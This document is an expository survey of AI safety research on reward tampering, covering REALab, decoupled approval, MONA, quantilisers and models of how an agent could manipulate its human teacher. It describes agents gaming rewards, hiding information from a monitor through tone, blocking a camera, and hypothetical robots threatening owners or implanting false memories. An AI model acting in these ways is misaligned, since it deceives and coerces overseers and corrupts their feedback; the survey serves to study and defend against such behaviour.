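*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where an agent can tamper with its feedback. The agent has no separate reward channel. It gets feedback through pairs of blocks on the floor, and the distance between the two blocks in a pair encodes a number. The agent can push or throw these blocks like any other object. Moving one block in a pair falsifies the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every reading from then on. The blocks represent whatever supplies feedback in the real world, including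 a human user whose preferences an assistant could influence.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, then replaced rewards with approval, a score for how good an action is, taking into account its long-term consequences. Because the score already covers the future, the agent can be myopic and choose the action with the highest expected approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the approval it receives.

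This decoupling is weaker than in the 2017 model, where the agent could receive feedback about any state. Here the question is always about the agent's current state, but usually about an action it isn't taking.

Suppose a robot can work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the robot always asks about the action it takes, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose it picks the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at random, and presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to the scores for both actions, so working averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5. The difference of 1 matches the difference in true approval, and the robot learns to work.

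The general proof is short. The agent adjusts its policy π after each answer by an amount proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s),

where k is the action it asked about, δ is the true approval, c is the corruption and the last factor is the change in the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws k independently of the action that causes c, the average contribution of the corruption is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, and making one more likely makes others less likely. On average, therefore, the agent learns exactly as if nobody had tampered with the feedback.

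The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the question was. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The main exception is an action that raises only its own score, such as a button that makes the supervisor approve of pressing buttons. If that button adds 10 only to answers about itself, a robot that presses it half the time gets an average score of 5 for the button and 1 for working, and learns to press it more. If the robot presses it less than one time in ten, the button's average falls below 1 and the robot learns to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work despite such actions if the agent rarely takes them, but they leave the proof to later work.

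In the task used to test the method, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then opens a door to a large one worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
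| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Learning from true rewards, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate at which an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, the method in the proof above, matched that rate. The Q-learning version needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, its tampering rate was 19 percent.

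Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness, before any decoupling. The agent with ordinary approval collected apples until it came across a block, threw the block to raise its score, and went back to the apples. It tampered when it had the opportunity but did not seek opportunities out. How much decoupling adds therefore depends on whether the agent encounters such opportunities on the way to its goal.

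The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning also makes approval look better than it is. The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so the agents were in effect learning from a teacher who knew how to do the task. A human would have to judge actions the agent never takes by imagining their consequences, which is harder than judging what happened. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could supervise.

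The penalty for tampering failed, even though its detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that the detector had not been trained on. The agent that trained against the detector learned to move first one block and then the other, a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the short-sighted half of this design for language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Where an ordinary agent maximises its total reward over time, a MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

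rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

An ordinary agent may go to a state because it will receive a false reward there. A MONA agent has no such motive, because the reward in a state does not count towards its choice to go there. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick, as long as they would not have approved of the step that sets it up. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, with each action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and reward, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward.

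The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

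In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent soon stopped triggering the monitor but still did better than was possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's did not change.

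The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode should end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned further ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent never did. The overseer's estimates did not have to be accurate, but the noisier they were, the further ahead the agent had to plan to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a planning horizon long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

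How the overseer arrives at the approval affects what the agent learns. In another test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The training remained short-sighted, but the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the text without knowing why.

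The drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks developers could still mostly detect and correct.

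MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The same gap appeared in REALab, where the agent with ordinary approval was just as short-sighted but still threw the blocks it came across. Decoupling addresses some of these cases, because an action that falsifies the next score is no longer reinforced by it. The two methods could be combined, using approval that ignores outcomes to protect against multi-step plans and separate questions to protect against tampering within a single step. Both would still rely on an overseer who judges each action correctly.

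## Choosing at random among high-reward options

Many agents will have no feedback except their own reward. Everitt and colleagues note that an ordinary reinforcement learner is often much easier to build than an agent that learns from a person's actions, and that one that learns from stories or careful evaluations may be harder still to build. They therefore asked whether an agent that sees only rewards, some of which may be false, could do better than the two agents that ended up in state 10. Their agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the one with the highest. The idea comes from the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a workshop in 2016.

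### Taylor's quantiliser

Taylor addressed utility functions that leave out something the designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser has a utility function and a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions whose total probability under γ is p, and draws one of these in proportion to γ. (Taylor writes q for p, but here q is the number of corrupt states.) With 1,000 equally likely actions and p = 0.1, it picks one of the best 100 at random. With p = 1 it samples from γ, and as p approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

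No action becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was under γ. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, multiplying by it and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/p) · Σ γ(a) · c(a),

where P(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. If a human trader would crash the market with one action in a million, a quantiliser with p = 0.1 would do so with at most one in 100,000. The designers don't need to know what the cost is, only that γ rarely incurs it.

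Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a cost is zero for every action except a, an agent can meet the bound only if P(a) ≤ γ(a)/p, and the same reasoning applies to every other action. The agent then maximises expected utility by giving the highest-utility actions as much probability as this limit allows, which is quantilising. The guarantee is strongest for imitation and absent for maximisation, and the online essay *When to use quantilization* describes the choice of p as a trade-off between the utility the designers wrote down and a guarantee on the part they left out.

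An older proposal was an agent that accepts any action above some level of expected utility. Such an agent might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to exceed the level. A quantiliser will rarely build one if people rarely do, because γ then gives that action little weight.

MIRI lists two situations in which quantilisers do badly. In the first, ordinary actions have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose a typical human action is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Imitating people then does zero net good on average, but the expected harm, counting only the harm, is 50. With p = 0.1, the bound allows an expected harm of 500, which is more than any action can do, so it gives no protection.

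The second is repeated choice. Suppose an agent names a number between 0 and 1 at each of 1,000 steps and earns that number, and γ is uniform. If it quantilises each step separately with p = 0.1, it earns 0.95 per step on average, but a particular sequence of six choices can become a million times as likely as under γ. If it quantilises over whole sequences, no sequence becomes more than ten times as likely, but the best tenth of sequences averages only about 0.516 per step, barely above the 0.5 from random choice.

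### The regret bound

The 2017 agent first walks at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. In Taylor's terms, γ is uniform over states and p is the share of states that reach the threshold. The house robot would look for many ways of getting a high reward and then choose one at random.

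Suppose that at most q states are corrupt, that the environment is easy in the sense defined earlier, and that the designers have not marked any states as safe. Write |S| for the number of states and |Sᵟ| for the number in the pool from which the agent draws. Every state in the pool has an observed reward of at least δ. At worst, q of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

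δ · (1 − q/|Sᵟ|).

In an easy environment, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more, so the pool contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. No agent can earn more than 1 per step, which gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

A higher threshold raises the reward of the honest states in the pool but makes the pool smaller, so each corrupt state is more likely to come up. To find the best compromise, write x for 1 − δ and k for the corrupt share q/|S|. The guaranteed reward is then

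(1 − x)(1 − k/x) = 1 + k − (x + k/x).

The last bracket is smallest when x = √k. The best threshold is therefore δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the bound becomes

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The proof does not address the fact that the easy-environment condition is about true rewards while the pool depends on observed ones. Corruption could lower the observed rewards of good states and leave the pool with fewer than (1 − δ)|S| states. The bound still holds, because each good state that corruption keeps out of the pool leaves one fewer corrupt state that could enter it with a low true reward.

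| Corrupt states | Best threshold | Chance of drawing a corrupt state | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | at most 3% | at most 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | at most 10% | at most 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | at most 20% | at most 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | at most 50% | at most 0.75 |

With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the quantilising agent's worst-case regret is at most 0.09 per step, compared with 0.999 for the two earlier agents. In the ten-state example, the best threshold is 0.55 and the pool consists of states 6 to 10, whose true rewards average 0.62. The pool excludes state 1, where the true reward is 1, so the agent's regret is 0.38, instead of 0.9.

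Because of the square root, the guarantee is strong only when the corrupt share is very small. The designers also need an estimate of q to set the threshold. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns.

### Why randomness helps

When some rewards are false, an agent can do better by choosing at random among high-reward options than by always choosing the highest. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. If a program happens to receive those few lists, shuffling each list before sorting it makes the slow case unlikely. Similarly, a few false rewards are harmless to most policies but disastrous for one that always pursues the highest observed reward.

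A maximiser will find the state with the highest false reward, even if that reward arose by accident. An agent that picks at random from a pool of 100 high-reward states will settle on that state only one time in 100.

The randomness used in standard reinforcement learning doesn't give this protection. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A softmax agent favours actions with higher estimated values but gives every action some chance. Both agents choose among actions rather than states, and many actions can lead to the same corrupt state.

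Suppose there are two states and 100 actions. Action 1 leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99. The other 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Both agents value these 99 actions more highly than action 1. Even an agent that chose actions uniformly at random would be in the corrupt state 99 percent of the time, and its true reward would average about 0.01. The quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so its true reward averages 0.495.

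One weakness of drawing from states is that the result depends on how many are corrupt. Suppose the robot can be in any of 100 rooms, with its sensor either intact or rewired to report 1. If ten rooms have a true reward of 0.9 or more, a threshold of 0.9 gives a pool of ten states with an intact sensor and 100 with a rewired one, so the robot picks a rewired state ten times out of eleven. Taylor's base distribution could prevent this, since people rarely rewire a robot's sensor, but the uniform distribution gives all 200 states the same probability.

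The boat race has a similar problem, because there are many slightly different ways to circle in the lagoon. If the threshold is higher than normal racing can achieve, every option that meets it involves circling. Choosing among the best-scoring *human* races would probably avoid this problem.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles have a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. All other tiles have a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall earns 0. They compared the quantilising agent at three thresholds with Q-learning, which explored at random on 10 percent of steps, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, the average rewards per step were:

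| Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Standard deviation of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.0006 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.32 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax did better but still earned only half of the 0.22 true reward an agent would get by standing on a random tile. Nobody could tell Q-learning from the quantilising agent by observed reward alone.

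These results are close to what the agent's definition implies. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each selects the same five tiles (the four goals and the corrupt one). The agent should settle on a goal in four runs out of five, for an average true reward of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The differences between the results for the three thresholds are small enough to be chance. The standard deviation is large because the agent earns a true reward of about 0.9 per step in most runs and nothing in roughly one run in five.

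The same calculation predicts an average of 0.60 with two goal tiles, which fits the results, and 0.45 with one. With one tile, the agent earned 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The first figure could be due to chance, since an average over 100 such runs has a standard error of about 0.045, but the other two are seven and nine standard errors below the prediction. A reward of 0.049 would mean that the agent reached the goal in about one run in twenty instead of one in two.

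This result also conflicts with the theory. At a threshold of 0.8, with one honest and one corrupt tile in the pool, the first inequality in the proof guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.8 · 1/2 = 0.4. The program therefore seems not to have drawn evenly from the tiles above the threshold. The experiment ran on AIXIjs, and Aslanides's README for that software does not list a quantilising agent. The discrepancy remains unexplained, and it matters because the case with one goal tile is the hardest of the three.

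The grid also does not meet the conditions of the theorem. In an easy environment, at least 13 of the 25 tiles would have a true reward of 0.5 or more, but at most four do. The bound still holds for four goal tiles at a threshold of 0.8, because the proof requires enough high-reward states only at the threshold the agent uses. At 0.8 it requires five, which the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile provide. The guaranteed reward is 0.64, and the agent earned 0.765. With fewer goal tiles, there are fewer than five high-reward states, and the guarantee falls to 0.53 for two goal tiles and 0.4 for one.

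### Quantilising over policies

Most agents, such as delivery robots, have to keep moving to earn reward. Drawing at random from all policies with high observed reward would extend the method to these agents, but it can fail in the same way as softmax. If thousands of routes pass through one corrupt state with very high observed reward, almost every policy in the pool will get its reward from that state.

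Everitt and colleagues therefore make sure that the policies in the pool get their rewards from different states. They define a state's contribution to a policy as the long-run share of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of m states *supports* a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/m. Suppose a robot goes round a loop of four states, two with an observed reward of 1 and two with 0. Each rewarding state contributes 1/4, so the two together support the policy at δ = 1/2.

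The general agent works in four steps:

1. It estimates the long-run reward of every policy that depends only on the current state, and how much each state contributes.
2. It chooses sets of states that do not overlap, each supporting some policy at level δ, so that together they cover as many states as possible.
3. It draws one state at random from all the states covered.
4. It follows the policy that this state's set supports.

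A policy with a larger supporting set is proportionally more likely to be selected. This is sensible because a policy that relies on 20 states earns nothing only if all 20 are corrupt, whereas one corrupt state is enough if the policy relies on that state alone.

The regret bound has the same form as before, 1 − δ(1 − q/|Sᵟ|), where |Sᵟ| is now the number of states covered. The bound is usually weak because δ cannot exceed the average reward of the policies. If a robot earns a reward of 1 in some states but spends nine steps in ten travelling between them and earning nothing, δ is at most 0.1. The bound on regret is then at least 0.9, even if no state is corrupt.

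Part of this weakness arises because the proof measures regret against an agent that earns 1 at every step, although no agent could earn more than 0.1 here if all of them have to travel that much. The agent's guaranteed reward, δ(1 − q/|Sᵟ|), could be close to this maximum. The guarantee is therefore more useful than it appears from the regret bound, provided the good policies do not all depend on the same few states.

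The agent is also impossible to run in an environment of any realistic size. Even on a grid of 25 tiles with five actions each, the first step has to evaluate about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies. The second step then has to search through combinations of their supporting sets. Everitt and colleagues present the definition as theoretical and leave a practical version to later work.

### Limits on optimisation in language models

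Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model on the scores of a reward predictor. Outputs with the highest scores may exploit the predictor's mistakes. A common remedy is a penalty on the model's divergence from a base model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/γ(a)),

where P(a) and γ(a) are now the probabilities that the trained and base models produce output a. A comment on the online essay *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that keeping a model close to a safe one is therefore not what is distinctive about Taylor's work. The commenter considers the optimality theorem more important, because it applies when designers know a safe policy but know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

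The two kinds of limit differ most for rare disasters. A quantiliser with p = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.30. If the base model produces some disastrous output once in a million times, the quantiliser produces it at most once in 100,000. A model that produces it one time in five and otherwise imitates the base model has a KL divergence of only 2.26. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so a limit on it permits a very large increase for one output if the rest change little. Training would favour such a model if the reward predictor overrated that output by enough.

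Best-of-N sampling comes closer to quantilising. The base model writes N answers, and the program returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. Best-of-10 therefore has the same guarantee against unknown harms as a quantiliser with p = 0.1. It performs slightly worse, since its answer is on average at the 91st percentile of the base model's answers, compared with the 95th for the quantiliser. A developer could also approximate the quantiliser directly by generating many answers and returning a random one from the top tenth.

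Both methods need more computation as p shrinks, because the program has to generate at least 1/p answers for each one it returns. Training a single model to behave like a quantiliser would avoid this extra computation. One contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train such a model is an open problem.

The guarantee would help against flawed verifiers like those Egashira and colleagues studied. If one answer in 100,000 exploited the verifier before training, best-of-10 sampling would return such an answer with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, however highly the verifier scored it.

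## Ways to influence a human teacher, and which of them the models cover

A quantilising agent treats all false rewards alike, whether they come from a wet sensor or a deceived supervisor. The source matters for an agent that learns from people. A human teacher has to see what the agent has done, judge it and report the judgment, and the agent can interfere at each step.

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter collected examples of ways to influence a teacher and described the chain that leads from the world to the agent. The state of the world affects what the teacher observes, the teacher turns the observation into data (a reward, say, or an answer to a question), and the data reaches the agent or its reward predictor. The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the world, but its actions can also affect every later link in the chain. For a reward maximiser, any history in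 which it receives the full reward at every step is optimal, however it got that reward.

### From the world to the agent

An agent can mislead its teacher without tampering with its own sensors. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, an agent that was supposed to grab an object instead placed its hand where a non-expert would think it was holding the object. Everitt and Hutter's other examples of influence on teachers are hypothetical. In one, the agent hacks its teacher's Facebook feed and inserts stories about how much it has improved the world. These stories could mislead the teacher about everything they don't see for themselves, not just about one scene as in the grasping experiment.

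The agent can also change how the teacher judges. In one example, it invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its supervisor unlimited access to it. In another, it uses subtle cues to make the supervisor falsely remember that the agent did a good deed and has not yet been rewarded for it. This supervisor may perceive the present world accurately, and gives the reward in good faith.

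A threat changes only what the teacher reports. A household robot receives its rewards from a remote control that requires the owner's fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward, anyone comes too close, or the charging outlet loses power. The owner knows how badly the robot is behaving but gives it full reward anyway. The fingerprint check and encryption don't help, because they protect the signal only after the owner has decided what to send. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a person can be a misspecified reward function for their own utility function.

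An agent can also corrupt the data, which comes further along the chain. The robot that would rather make paper clips than pencils does this by asking a leading question. An AI that manages water, electricity, traffic and public funding for a city government does it more crudely. It learns what residents want from a web form and, while trying out a better form, discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It then approves all its own actions, including the action of approving its own actions, so the residents' answers count for less and less.

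The reward signal itself is at the end of the chain. A robot whose owner rewards it by pressing a button on its head can press the button by banging its head against a wall.

These cases differ in how easily other people could uncover them. A threatened owner of the records could tell a friend the truth once the robot is out of earshot, but an owner with a false memory would tell the friend the same thing they told the robot. Comparing reports from several places can therefore expose a threat but may not expose a false memory.

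### How the two models represent these routes

In the 2016 model, the teacher's verdict is always correct, so any error in the observed reward must come from the delusion function d. The 2017 model's corruption function K can represent an error anywhere on the path to the observed reward.

| What the agent does | 2016 model | 2017 model |
|---|---|---|
| Stages a grasp or hacks a news feed | Cannot represent it as a teacher's mistake, only as part of d | K, in states where the deception is in place |
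| Gives a drug or implants a memory | Only as part of d | K, if the state includes the teacher's condition |
| Threatens the teacher | Only as part of d | K, in states where the threat holds |
| Asks a leading question | Yes, if r is an answer and C allows for the wording | False feedback in the state where the agent asks |
| Submits its own feedback | Yes, as d | K, in every state where the agent can do so |
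| Presses its own reward button | Yes, as d | K, in states where it does so |
| Changes what the teacher really wants | No, because u\* is fixed | No, because each state has one fixed true reward |

The leading question fits the more general form of the 2016 model, in which r can be an answer and the state includes the wording of the question. Suppose the robot thinks its supervisor is equally likely to want paper clips or pencils, and that people answer a neutral question truthfully nine times in ten. The answer "paper clips" then raises its belief in paper clips to 0.9. Suppose also that 99 percent of people who want paper clips and 97 percent of those who want pencils answer "paper clips" to the leading question. If C contains these figures, that answer raises the belief only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.97), or about 0.505.

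If C treats every question as neutral, the belief rises to 0.9 even though the robot could have predicted the answer with 98 percent confidence. But C would give that answer a probability of only one half. Consistency-preserving (CP) actions are those after which B and C agree on the probability of each piece of evidence, so a robot limited to CP actions is not allowed to ask the question.

### Persuasion as delusion in the 2016 model

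The 2016 model covers deception, drugs and threats only if it is reinterpreted. A teacher whom the agent has persuaded to approve of a bad state does not emit u\*(s), so the model's description of the teacher is false. Keeping the theorem requires treating the teacher's perception and judgment as part of d. The inner reward is then the verdict an uninfluenced, fully informed teacher would give, and d covers everything between that verdict and the reward the agent observes.

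Suppose a robot can paint its owner's kitchen green. Without influence, the owner would value this at either 1 or −1, and C assigns each value a probability of one half. Painting therefore has an expected utility of 0, the same as leaving the kitchen alone. The robot also knows an argument for green kitchens that always persuades this owner. If it paints the kitchen and makes the argument, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C still assigns it one half. An unconstrained agent expects to conclude that the owner wanted a green kitchen, so it values the plan at 1 and carries it out. The CP rule excludes the plan because B and C assign different probabilities to the reward.

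The rule works if the robot can predict the result of its argument, even if it does not recognise the argument as manipulative. The rule excludes a reliable drug, threat or false memory in the same way. This is a considerable advantage, because nobody has a good definition of manipulation to program in.

The test fails, however, when the robot underestimates its own influence. If B predicts that the argument will leave the odds at one half when it always succeeds, the action passes the test and the robot believes the approval. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent deludes itself only on purpose, partly because altering a sensor takes deliberate effort. This assumption is much less plausible when the teacher is a person, because almost anything the robot says to its owner may change the owner's mind, while it will rarely rewire a camera by accident.

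The rule also permits influence that makes the verdict worthless without changing its odds. Suppose the owner adopts whatever opinion a certain design critic holds, and the robot shows the owner the critic's review without having read it. If the critic is equally likely to approve or disapprove, and the agent's description of the state does not include the critic's opinion, B and C both give a reward of 1 a probability of one half, so showing the review is CP. The robot will then become certain of what the owner wants, but it will be wrong half the time.

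Showing the review is CP only if the robot hasn't read it, because a robot that has read it can predict the verdict. Everitt and Hutter expect their agent to prefer an informative signal to a distorted one, but the robot has no reason to do so here. It interprets the reward through C, which treats the critic's opinion as if it were the owner's, so it expects to learn as much from the distorted signal as from the informative one.

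Obtaining C is a more serious difficulty. Everitt and Hutter suggest that designers recover it from B in situations where they are sure that the agent has not tampered with anything. If persuasion counts as delusion, the designers must also be sure that nobody else has improperly influenced the teacher. Suppose a paint company's advertising has already raised the share of owners who approve of green kitchens from 50 to 90 percent, and the designers base C on these owners. The robot then gives painting an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although painting's real value is still 0.

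The CP rule then protects the effect of the advertising, because it allows any influence that keeps approval at 90 percent. If the robot could return approval to 50 percent by telling owners what the advertisements left out, B and C would disagree, and the robot would have to stay silent. The same happens without an advertiser if the owners don't know that the paint is toxic. The rule only compares the odds before and after, so it treats a lie and a relevant fact the same way.

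Counting the teacher's mind as part of d also creates a problem for the utility functions. Everitt and Hutter want the candidate functions to depend only on the inner state, which excludes d, but people care about their own state of mind. If part of the owner's brain belongs to d, a utility function that values the owner's happiness is no longer inner-state-based. Leaving that part out of d avoids this, but then the model cannot describe a drug that alters the owner's verdict. The drug in the 2018 report makes the supervisor happier and also makes their approval meaningless.

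### Lasting persuasion in the 2017 model

In the 2017 model of Everitt and colleagues, K can represent a deceived teacher if the deception depends on where the agent is. Suppose the grasp looks real only from one camera angle. Then the states in which the teacher watches from that angle are corrupt, and reports from other states correct the error. The majority-vote theorem can also apply to the hostage-taker, if the owner can evaluate it from enough places that the threat does not reach.

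When persuasion lasts, the state has to include whether the owner has been persuaded, because K is fixed for each state. A robot that moves between several rooms then has two states for each room, one where the owner is persuaded and one where the owner is not. Half of the states may therefore be corrupt, in which case the majority vote fails as it did for the rewired sensor.

Safe states could still make the theorem apply. If the designers know that the owner starts out unpersuaded, the robot can trust what the owner says at first. One report about each room is then enough, assuming that a room is worth the same whether or not the owner is persuaded. But the theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Unlike a faulty sensor, which a technician can repair, a false memory may be permanent, and then the robot can never return to the states in which the owner is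 unpersuaded.

The agent in the proof explores at random, which is dangerous when some actions are irreversible. Suppose that at each step the owner evaluates one of ten rooms, drawn at random, and there is a 1 percent chance that the robot permanently persuades the owner. The robot needs about 29 steps on average to hear about all ten rooms, and the chance that it persuades the owner before then is about one in four. More exploration afterwards does not help, because every new report comes from a persuaded owner. A robot that asked all its questions before doing anything else would run less risk, but asking can also influence people.

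Everitt and colleagues note that in the basic model, which has no decoupled feedback, the source of the corruption does not matter, so quantilising is still available. But with half the states corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.29 and the bound on regret is 0.91 per step, which guarantees a true reward of only 0.09. Even this guarantee assumes an easy environment, in which persuasion can be undone.

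They list two open questions that bear directly on the persuaded teacher. The first is what happens if the agent cannot see its state or receives a false signal about it. The second is what happens if the corruption function changes over time and the agent can influence it, as when the agent builds a delusion box around itself.

The proofs require that the agent can see the whole state and that K is fixed, so they don't cover a persuaded teacher. Which requirement fails depends on how the model defines the state. If the state includes the owner's beliefs, K stays fixed but part of the state is hidden, because a robot can see which room it is in but not what its owner has come to believe. It could ask, but an owner with a false memory would sincerely deny having one. If the state includes only the rooms, the agent can see all of it, but K changes, because the same kitchen gets an honest evaluation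 on Monday and a false one on Tuesday.

Suppose the owner rated the kitchen 0.2 for a month and now rates it 0.9. The robot can tell from the ratings that something has changed, but not whether it has misled the owner, whether it has taught them something, or whether the owner now wants a different kitchen.

### When the teacher's preferences change

In that last case, neither rating is false. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that a person has one fixed reward function. They extend the Markov decision process with a set of cognitive states, θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ along with the rest of the world:

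T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same event can now have several values, one for each θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Their main example is a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it at +100. If the system stops showing it, his original preferences return. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. This is more than leaving him alone, so the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

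The reward functions alone don't justify dismissing the converted Bob's opinion as a product of manipulation. A child who hates piano practice and grows to love it could have the same reward functions, and many parents would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the problem may not be enough to determine which behaviour is right.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

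| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everyone they were before, so manipulation can pay in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Allows no improvement on that development, and can still reward influence |
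| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, using only policies that leave their development unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version they could become, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

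A system that serves Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by changing them for their own sake, but it can still influence him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to drift away. It can also change preferences as a side effect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though that life scores −10 per step by his later preferences.

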